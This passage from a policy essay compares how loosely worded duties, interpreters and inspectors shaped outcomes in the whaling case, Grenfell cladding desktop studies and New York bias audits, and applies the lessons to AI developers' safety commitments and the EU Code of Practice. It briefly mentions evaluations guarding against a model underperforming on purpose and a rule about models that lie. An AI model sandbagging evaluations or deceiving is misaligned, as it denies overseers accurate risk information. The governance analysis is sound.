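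The ruling ended JARPA II, but in 2015 Japan started a new Antarctic research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea, so the court could no longer judge its whaling unless Japan agreed. In 2019 Japan left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

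Birch, the invented company that assessed its half-trained model in a day, would probably do badly under the same method. But a judge compares a programme with its stated aims, so Birch could do better by stating a modest one, such as forming "an initial view" of the model's knowledge. Developers also seldom publish in advance how many tests they plan to run, whereas Japan had published targets for every species. Finally, the court was considering whether there was too much killing in the name of research. To decide whether a developer had done too little testing, a judge would need some idea of what an adequate programme looks like, a question the judges in this case avoided.

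### Desktop assessments of cladding

English building regulations require outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Before 2017, the official guidance, Approved Document B, described two main ways to meet this requirement in tall buildings. A builder could use insulation and "filler material" that would barely burn, or rely on a large-scale fire test, in which technicians put up a mock wall about eight metres high and light a fire at its base.

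In 2014 the Building Control Alliance, which represented the inspectors who approve building work, published a note describing a cheaper alternative to testing. A builder without a test result for a particular wall could submit a *desktop study*, in which a fire specialist gave an opinion on whether the wall would pass.

Testing every possible wall would be impractical. With five kinds of insulation, five kinds of panel and four kinds of fire barrier, a builder can put together 100 walls. If laboratories have tested ten of them, someone has to judge the other 90 without a test or forbid them. A specialist can reason well from good evidence, but can still misjudge a wall because its parts interact. Suppose insulation A passes with panel X, and insulation B passes with panel Y. A specialist might infer that A would pass with Y. But Y could burn and ignite A, even though A survived behind X,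 and the cavity between them can act as a chimney.

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people. The chairman of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the flames spread so fast mainly because of aluminium panels with polyethylene cores. Nobody appears to have commissioned a desktop study or a large-scale test for the tower's wall, so desktop studies were not the direct cause.

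Another undefined term, "filler material", mattered more there. Soon after the fire, the government maintained that the plastic core of such a panel was a filler material and that the panels had therefore never met the guidance. Many people in the industry had taken "filler" to mean something used to fill gaps. The government could have settled the dispute years earlier by changing a sentence in the guidance. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, concluded that the responsible department was well aware of the dangers of combustible cladding by 2016 and had failed to act on what it knew.

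The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also showed that a physical test can mislead. Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower, added fire-resistant boards to the rig for a large-scale test in 2014. One of its wall systems passed, and the company did not mention the boards in its marketing. A ban on desktop studies would not have prevented this. The inquiry called it "essential" to test products by appropriate methods and to support claims about them with reliable information on the results.

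The engineer Judith Hackitt led a review of the rules after the fire. According to Designing Buildings' *Hackitt review of the building regulations and fire safety, final report*, the review recommended far fewer desktop studies but did not recommend banning them, because some products cannot be tested at full scale. The government then tightened Approved Document B. It now warns builders not to use an assessment to avoid a necessary test, and allows assessments only where enough relevant test evidence exists, though deciding what counts as "enough" and "relevant" still requires judgement.

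In December 2018 the government made a separate change that did more for the most dangerous buildings. It banned most combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. Desktop studies had been used to decide whether such materials were acceptable, but neither a favourable opinion nor a favourable test can now justify a panel with a polyethylene core on those walls.

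AI regulators can't impose such a ban, because nobody knows which ingredients make a model safe. Developers do rely on something like desktop studies. When Google answered questions about its updated Deep Think mode, for example, it cited the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro. But developers have less excuse than builders, because a fire test destroys an expensive mock-up, whereas a developer can put thousands of questions to the finished model for a modest sum. They have a better excuse for skipping slower work, such as experiments with volunteers or months of expert attacks.

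### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring and promotion software, called "automated employment decision tools," unless an independent auditor has carried out a *bias audit* of the software within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

Unlike the other texts, this law defines its check. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor must calculate an *impact ratio* for each race and gender category. This is the rate at which the tool selects people in that category, divided by the highest rate for any category. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the law doesn't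 require an employer to do anything about a low ratio except publish it.

The definition still has gaps. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. They also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

The wording that decides who is covered leaves a much larger gap. The law applies only to a tool that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, the tool's score must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as an interview therefore needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their recruiters do this, and they don't have to tell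 anyone their conclusion.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the result in *Null Compliance* by having 155 students look up 391 employers and record what a job applicant would find. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the notice to candidates, both under 5%.

The other 373 employers, for which no audit report was found, did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it and decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law didn't cover it, and some may have ignored the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because the absence of an audit doesn't reveal which explanation is true. The law itself makes compliance unverifiable in these cases. Nearly all of the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

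The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, then examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in the December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. The Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's consumer protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) reports that the fine for a first violation can be as little as $500.

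The city had the most trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Regulators most need to find these employers, but applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they can't easily complain.

An AI developer is usually easier to identify than a New York employer that uses screening software. Few companies build the most capable models, and they publicize them heavily, so reporters noticed at once when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Models that a developer uses only internally are more like the New York case, because outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about. The impact ratio is also a poor guide to what a definition could achieve for AI, because an auditor can calculate it by dividing one selection rate by another,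 while nobody has a comparable formula for whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### Definition, interpreter or inspection

| Case | Definition of the key term | Who could rule on it | Could outsiders check the facts? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | None in the treaty, but a shared reading | Nobody with compulsory powers so far | For large explosions, but not very small ones | Accusations unresolved |
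| Whaling | None | The International Court of Justice | Yes, from published plans and catch figures | Court stopped one programme; Japan later left |
| Cladding | Partial | Building inspectors and the government | Rarely | Weak practice until after the fire |
| Bias audits | Fairly exact for the audit, loose for coverage | The city, though employers judged their own coverage first | Only if the employer disclosed its use of a tool | Few published audits |

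How precisely a test was defined did not reliably predict the outcome in these four cases. Only New York defined its check with a formula, yet very few employers published an audit. The court in the whaling case refused to define its key term and still produced the clearest verdict of the four. Wording still mattered in New York, because the drafters defined the audit exactly but coverage loosely, which left employers latitude over whether the law applied to them. AI laws could have the same problem if they specified a test in detail but let each developer decide which of its models were "frontier" models.

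An authoritative interpreter made the difference in the whaling case, where Japan had relied on its own view of its permits for decades. The judges in that case were independent of Japan. England also had interpreters, since an inspector had to approve each building and the government could rewrite its guidance at any time. But the inspectors' own association published the note that set out the desktop route, and officials did not change the guidance after they learned of the danger. American courts similarly came to accept employers' equal-opportunity offices as evidence of compliance.

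The evidence for inspection is the most direct, because in two of the cases the wording stayed the same while the checking varied. In New York, two public bodies applied the same law, and one found a single potential violation while the Comptroller found seventeen. Under the test-ban treaty, the monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but it cannot settle a dispute about two faint tremors in China. Both comparisons are imperfect, because no judge has confirmed the Comptroller's findings, and governments have political reasons to avoid large nuclear tests besides the fear of detection.

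Inspectors also need a standard to check against. The Comptroller could look for missing audits because the law requires employers to publish them, and detectors at a nuclear test site would be of little use if the powers had never agreed that a self-sustaining reaction was forbidden. So a definition probably matters most where someone is able to apply it. In the whaling case, the facts were already public, but there was no judge. In the Chinese case, the meaning was mostly settled, but the accusers and the accused lack an inspection that both would accept.

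Four cases are too few to separate these causes properly, and these four are not a fair sample. Lawyers and researchers study them because something went wrong or ended in court. An undefined "assessment" that everyone carries out sensibly attracts no lawsuit or public inquiry, so the cases can't show how often undefined wording leads to weak practice.

The voluntary AI commitments share the worst feature of each case. The Seoul text doesn't define "assess", gives no one authority to interpret it and provides for no inspection. The EU's AI Act has fewer of these problems, because the European Commission can demand access to a model and a court can rule on what the Act means. California has courts and an Attorney General with subpoena powers, but a judge there would mostly interpret a framework that the developer wrote, much as New York City had to start from each employer's view of its own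 software.

Developers can also escape their commitments more easily than Japan did. Japan had to publicly leave a 73-year-old convention to escape its rules. A company can drop an inconvenient voluntary promise by publishing a new version of its framework, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause development.

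## How much of the shortfall is due to wording

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores how well all sixteen signatories kept their White House commitments. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The average company earned about 53% of the available points, but a missing point doesn't always mean that a company broke a promise.

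### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

The researchers split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to words in the text, such as whether a company red-teams its models internally or whether it protects children. Two of them independently answered every question for every company, 480 answers each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. All four authors settled disagreements by discussion.

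OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming every risk the commitment lists, including weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. Anthropic's point may be generous, because the reason given for it covers national security, weapons and "trust and safety", but not tool use or self-replication. Elsewhere, however, the researchers credit Anthropic with evaluating autonomous replication.

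Automatic passes raise the average. Eight companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. Palantir got full marks for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Without these passes, the overall average falls to about 50%. The average for weight security is 23% with Palantir's pass and 17% without it, and the paper contains both figures. Wang and colleagues give the overall average as 52% in the abstract of the published version.

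The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. Two people who awarded points at random 53% of the time would agree on about half the answers (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50), so the scorers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement, along with uneven detail in the companies' documents. Agreement rates for each question would help separate the two causes. If wording were the main cause, disagreements should cluster on phrases such as "advancing privacy", whereas uneven detail should produce disagreements about the same few companies on many questions.

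### What a zero means

A company got a zero when the researchers found no published evidence that met their criterion. The company might have done nothing, done the work without publishing it, or described the work too briefly. Companies that published nothing usually broke no commitment by doing so, because only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required them to publish anything about their conduct.

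The researchers also published a reason for each score. The fourteen companies other than Scale AI and Stability AI received 27 zeros on the three red-teaming questions. The researchers found no relevant evidence for nine of these. In the other 18 cases, the company had described some related activity, but it fell short of the criterion or the researchers couldn't judge it.

Salesforce, for instance, had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because nothing showed that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Its two external exercises also earned no point, because the researchers couldn't tell how organised they were. Cohere earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, though the researchers found no evidence that it red-teamed its models internally. These scores probably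 don't reflect how thoroughly the two companies tested.

The White House is partly to blame for this, because its text contains no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues had to supply their own, and the reasons they give show how much depends on which criteria they chose.

| Promise | Companies that met the researchers' criterion | Companies that described at least some such activity |
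|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 of 16 | At least 12 |
| External red-teaming | 8 of 16 | At least 12 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 5 of 16 | At least 10 |

Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published some safety evaluations but got no point for them, in most cases because the results did not cover severe risks such as biological weapons. It was reasonable for the researchers to require results on such risks, since the commitment mentions "areas such as dangerous capabilities". A company could still argue that its other evaluations were enough, because the same sentence lets companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish.

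The difference of four or five companies between the columns roughly measures how much the verdicts depend on undefined words, but it doesn't show how much more testing the companies would have done under better wording. With better wording, Salesforce might have run the same 19 exercises and added a sentence about what they covered.

Some zeros also concern models that the commitments did not cover. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful overall than any other on the market, but the researchers scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that did not meet that condition. Microsoft therefore did not break its promise by leaving weapons tests out of a report on Phi-4.

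### Precise and vague promises in one document

Comparing commitments within the White House list removes some of these difficulties, because the same companies made them at the same time and faced no penalty for breaking any of them. If vagueness were the main cause of low scores, the vaguest commitments should score worst.

Companies averaged 55% on the commitment on societal risks, which Wang and colleagues single out as the clearest example of vague wording. In it, companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. They averaged only 35% on the red-teaming commitment, which names specific dangers.

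But vague wording may also explain the higher score, because almost any constructive step can satisfy a promise to protect children. The researchers gave Meta that point for working with two child-safety organisations, though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit helpful steps and disregard conduct that worked against the promise.

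The four phrases in that commitment are about equally vague, but their scores differ widely. Twelve companies got the point for safety research, eleven for protecting children and ten for privacy, but only two for empowering their trust and safety teams. For the last, the researchers wanted a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. This demanding criterion probably explains much of the gap.

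The scoring can also require more than the promise did. The commitment on reporting by outsiders lets a company either create a bounty or add AI systems to an existing one, but the researchers awarded a point for each. The average score was 34%, but half the companies would have passed if either step had been enough.

Public reporting offers a better comparison because work done in private doesn't fulfill a promise to publish. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, and fifteen reported inappropriate uses. Only five reported the results of adversarial testing, although the text explicitly includes "the results". Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta described their methods or the kinds of testing they had used, but not the results.

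Vague wording probably doesn't explain why companies report capabilities more often than "the results of adversarial testing", since "capabilities" is no more precise. Companies want customers to know what a model can do and have less reason to advertise how it failed. This is the study's best evidence that naming what companies should publish does not get them to publish it, although the commitment was only that reports "should" include these results, and some of the models may have been out of scope.

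The Seoul commitments contain an even clearer promise, to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. Ambiguous wording can't explain this, because a company that publishes nothing has broken the promise under any definition of "publish". Two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026.

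*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

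Sixty percent of the signatories did what outsiders could easily check, but nearly all of those were weak on the part that the Seoul text left vague. This fits the idea that wording matters, but it also fits the simpler explanation that posting a document is much easier than deciding how many deaths to risk. The 65 criteria also ask for more than the companies promised, so a low score is not in itself a breach.

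### Outside findings and the missing duty to respond

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence of what happened after outsiders reported a problem. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

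Most of these required no action by a company. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, and they found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 (86%).

They counted only a specific mitigation, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or restricted access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. The 154 would therefore include a developer that quietly retrained its model a week after reading a report, or one that fixed the flaw without mentioning who had found it. The figure is a good measure of how rarely the public can trace a fix to a finding, but it probably overstates how often companies did nothing.

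In most of these cases, it is doubtful that the company had promised to respond. The White House text commits companies to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses, but not to answer the reports. Under the Seoul text, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a company can consider a finding, disagree with it and say nothing. A stronger duty begins when a model's risks reach the thresholds the company has set. However, a risk can meet the researchers' test for significance without reaching those thresholds, and the company usually decides for itself whether they have been reached.

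Most of these are not latitude cases, because there was no duty to respond, even a loosely worded one. As with Britain's early access to new models, no promise had been made, so a better definition of "evaluation" would not have produced any replies. Governments did not do much better. The Belfer Center researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

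A researcher could test whether the lack of a duty to reply matters by comparing similar findings made with and without an agreement that imposed one on the developer. If developers fixed more flaws under such agreements, and didn't only reply more often, the improvement could be credited to the duty.

### The retreat from pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on a wider range of conduct. For its July 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, up to 3 June. It also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies in up to six areas, each choosing how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

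The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The experts can also choose their own weights, which makes small differences between companies hard to interpret. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is more a policy position than a safety practice. The overall grades are therefore weak evidence of whether a company kept a particular promise.

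The index is more useful on how promises changed. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence gathering, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause if competitors do the same. She said OpenAI attached similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges.

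Vague wording did not cause this retreat, because the older pledges were clear enough that the companies had to change them, and anyone could compare the versions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. The newer promises are vaguer. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a coordinated pause, but according to the institute, the proposals don't define what would trigger or end one, or who would decide.

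### Penalties and competition

A company may ignore even a clear promise if there is no penalty for breaking it. The missing frameworks and unpublished adversarial testing results both suggest this. Separating the effect of penalties from that of wording would require changing the penalty while keeping the wording the same. California nearly did this in January 2026, when SB 53 made large developers' own frameworks enforceable. If a company had kept a clause word for word and then begun to follow it more carefully, the threat of a fine would be the most likely reason. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate documents for the new law, which spoils the comparison for two of the most important companies.

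Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, stressed competition as the explanation when he spoke to Krishan. He said that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race" and that only binding standards for everyone could work. But the companies racing hardest have the best records in the White House scores, and they should have the worst if competition were the main cause. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

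That doesn't rule out competition as a cause, because the forum's members are also among the richest and most closely watched developers. Wording can't explain much of the difference between companies in these figures either, since all of them signed nearly the same text. A better test of competition's effect would compare launches within one company. If the company tested for six weeks in quiet months but only ten days when a rival had just released a model, under the same policy, competition would be a more likely cause of the shorter testing than the policy's wording. Internal schedules could show this, but companies seldom publish them.

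The wording of a commitment can also take competition into account. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's 2025 framework newly allowed the company to consider how little risk a model added compared with competitors' models. Such a clause may be precise, but it makes a company's duty depend on how careful its competitors are.

### Secrecy, rewriting and immature methods

Secrecy is in principle the easiest of the rival explanations to test, because someone with confidential access could check the records of a company that scored zero. If an auditor found that Salesforce's 19 exercises had covered weapons and hacking, the company's only failing would be that it hadn't disclosed this.

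Companies have a good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, since details could help a thief. This may explain some of the very low scores on that commitment. But at least one developer satisfied each of the three questions about it, so some disclosure was evidently possible. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the 2026 index, the first edition for which it did not return the survey. Reviewers had many other complaints about xAI, and the grades don't show how much of the fall was due to the missing survey.

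Outside evaluators may also be unable to fill the gaps. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read contains a promise to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

Revisions make it harder to attribute the shortfall to wording, because vague wording can be the result of a weaker commitment instead of its cause. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI promised external red-team testing of its safeguards. It dropped that promise from the August version and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold with an example, a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, and later replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates". A company that wants more freedom may remove even a good definition at the next revision.

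The order of events could show whether a change in wording led to a change in practice or followed it. If a company hires outside testers before every launch until its policy changes from "will" to "may", and then stops, the old wording was probably why it kept hiring them. If it had stopped months before the change, the new wording only reflected what the company was already doing. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may also weaken its public text while improving its internal work, so the text alone can't settle the question.

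Rewriting commitments also biases any comparison made at a single date. If companies quietly delete the precise promises they find hardest to keep, the precise promises that remain will look unusually well kept.

A more sympathetic explanation is that the methods are immature, and companies can't run reliable tests that don't exist yet. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, but that doubts remained about the state of the science. If immature methods were the main problem, though, companies should do much better wherever good methods already exist.

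Stelling and colleagues' scores allow a rough check of how much of the shortfall is due to wording. They took the best score any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion and combined these scores into a "peer ceiling".

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and board oversight | 75% | 20% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 39% | 17% |

Banks and nuclear operators have used internal audits and risk committees for decades, whereas some methods for measuring the risks of AI may not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an "adoption problem" and risk analysis an "innovation problem". The ceilings fit this explanation. But the median company scores only three points higher on governance, where it could copy established practice, than on risk analysis, so immature methods can't be the whole explanation. Because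 these scores again rate documents, some companies may have better committees than their frameworks suggest.

According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run a trial measuring uplift in human volunteers on the flagship model the institute assessed. Such a trial is an ordinary controlled experiment, but it is slow and expensive, so time and money seem likelier obstacles than not knowing how to run one.

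### Why the causes don't add up to 100%

Even perfect data might not give a single figure for how much of the shortfall is due to wording, because the effects of wording and penalties can depend on each other. As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers could observe the percentage of companies that test their models properly under four kinds of duty.

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
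| Vague wording | 30% | 40% |
| Precise wording | 35% | 80% |

Precise wording adds five percentage points without a penalty and 40 with one. A penalty adds ten points to a vague duty and 45 to a precise one. Together they add 50 points, but there is no fair way to divide that gain between them, because 35 of the points require both.

Nearly all the promises that researchers have scored so far belong in the left-hand column. The unpublished test results and missing frameworks in that column suggest that clearer wording alone has had a modest effect on what companies do, but a large effect on whether outsiders can call it a breach. There is very little evidence about the right-hand column.

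SB 53 could provide some evidence, because it applies the same penalties to requirements that depend on a term it defines, "deploy", and to those that depend on one it doesn't, using a model "extensively" inside the company. Suppose developers all published their deployment reports on time but began their internal reviews at very different stages, some after ten employees had used a model and others after a thousand. The missing definition would be a plausible cause of the difference. Secrecy would be another, because the public can see a late report but not a late review. The comparison would therefore need an investigator who could read the companies' internal records.

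## What better definitions can repair and what they cost

The European Union has gone furthest in combining detailed wording with an investigator who can read a company's internal records. New York and Illinois have each built part of such a system. All three leave some elements of the evaluation duty unspecified, which has some justification because a precise rule about a fast-changing technology can cause problems too.

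### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires model evaluation using "standardised protocols and tools", including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Someone must therefore attack the model and keep a record, but the article doesn't specify who does this, how skilled they must be or how long they get.

"Standardised protocols" also hardly existed when the law passed. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research institute RAND, found no standards for the quality of model evaluations. They proposed several criteria, including internal validity (the result is accurate for the test itself), external validity (the result indicates behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility (others can get the same result). Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice until Europe publishes a formal standard. The safety chapter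 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes all three criteria.

The Code's definition of "model evaluation" would achieve little on its own. The glossary calls it "a systemic risk assessment technique that can be used in all stages" of an assessment, which could also describe a literature review. The Code closes this gap elsewhere by putting literature reviews under a separate measure, so a provider that has done one must still evaluate the model. The evaluation must include open-ended testing. Testers must also try to bring out the model's full abilities, with at least the skill of the attackers the provider is worried about, and guard against the model underperforming on purpose.

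The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk. The Seoul text lets the company decide what is appropriate, but under the Code an official can ask whether the company's method was suitable for finding the risk.

Birch, the invented company that spent a day quizzing a half-trained model, would do badly under these terms.

| Element | What the Code adds | What Birch did |
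|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A qualified internal team and, in most cases, independent outsiders | Used one of its engineers |
| Activity | Open-ended testing and serious attempts to bring out abilities | Asked multiple-choice questions |
| Which model | All versions that contribute to the risk, including the most advanced and the least safeguarded | Tested a half-trained copy |
| When | A full assessment before the model goes on the European market, and lighter checks throughout development | Stopped three months before training ended |
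| Standard | Validity and reproducibility, with 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks | Spent one day |
| What follows | A detailed report to the regulator | Published one sentence |

Providers may reuse earlier assessments that "are still appropriate", but Birch could hardly say that about results from before another three months of training. The 20 business days are an example, not a minimum, so a company could give its testers ten days, though it would at least have to argue to an official that this was enough.

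The Code gives the public less information than it gives the regulator. A provider's report to the regulator must contain all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The provider has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public will therefore be unable to verify many cases that the regulator can check.

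### Outside evaluators and two exemptions

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. This definition would exclude a consultant who took instructions from Birch on what to conclude. It is less clear whether a firm that earns a third of its income from one developer would qualify.

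The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, is working on that question. In July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. The experts asked for clarifications, including on financial and management independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A score could define the "who" element better than a single definition could, because independence is a matter of degree. A regulator might accept a moderately independent team for a routine update and require a more independent one for a model that could help with weapons.

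Providers can skip outside evaluation in two situations. One is when they can't find a qualified evaluator, despite an early search such as a public call open for 20 business days. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption makes sense while there are few qualified teams, though a provider could attract few applicants by offering poor terms.

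The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a given risk. Its scores on light benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences, and the provider must know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk. Such differences include safeguards, so a weaker model with weaker safeguards might not qualify, which answers part of the objection to OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.1. But the provider can use a reference model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, even if no outsider tested it. This loophole matters less each year, as new models become more capable than the old ones.

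The AI Office is also considering *embedded evaluation*, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for a long period with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026 for a workshop in January, asks how long such evaluators should stay, what they should see and when a provider may redact or delay their reports. A promise of "embedded evaluators" that left those questions open would have the same problem as a promise of "external" testing.

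### Enforcement since August 2026

Besides asking for access to a model, the AI Office can now demand documents, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Fines are capped at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The cap is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

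The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of the most capable models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents AI providers in their dealings with the office, describes a change from the "very cooperative" supervision of the year before. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response.

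These powers could let officials decide cases that are now unverifiable, but only if they check what providers tell them. An official who asks Birch how it tested its model and files the reply without checking it knows only what Birch chose to report. Uuk also reports on an open letter from three civil society groups, whose signatories include the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The letter warns that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

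The European Commission has started to interpret the Code too. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers who in a company must oversee, manage, monitor and check systemic risks. It interprets the words much as a court would and ends with a checklist for providers. A similar report on "state of the art" or "adequate access" could settle disputes before anyone sues, although courts would still have final authority over what the law means.

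### Where providers still set the standard

The Code requires providers to define risk tiers and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. xAI's rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time would probably not meet the capability requirement on its own, because lying is a tendency rather than a capability. But the provider still decides where each tier begins and what counts as acceptable. It has to justify these choices, but the Code doesn't specify how good the justification must be.

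Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this leaves the office enforcing definitions it has little power over. One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model refused to answer some questions in tests of its capabilities, and OpenAI chose to count those refusals as successes because it thought the model could probably have answered.

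The choice can matter more than the test. For example, the hypothetical model described earlier refused 120 of 200 questions about viruses and answered 60 of the other 80 correctly.

| How the company treats a refusal | Score |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 60 of 200, or 30% |
| As missing data | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| As a success | 180 of 200, or 90% |

OpenAI's choice was the cautious one for a test of dangerous abilities, because it makes the model look more capable. Another company could make the opposite choice, stay under a 50% threshold, and still report its score truthfully.

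Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where such judgements arise, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Providers would have to explain what they decided at each point, but the decisions would remain theirs. This would repair reporting and let officials compare companies. But it wouldn't set a standard, and a company could fill in the list with stock phrases. She thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target while the technology moves so quickly. That worry is fair for thresholds, but a regulator could surely set rules now for how refusals are treated.

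### What "audit" has to mean in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of a developer's internal controls and its compliance with a framework for which the developer writes most of the criteria.

If Birch's framework promises "appropriate evaluations before deployment", an auditor who finds the record of the one-day quiz may have to pass Birch. If Alder's framework promises an outside team six weeks with the release version, the auditor can compare the dates in the contract with the release date and check which version the team received. Alder could fail for giving the team only five weeks while Birch passes, so a careful lawyer would advise Alder to promise less.

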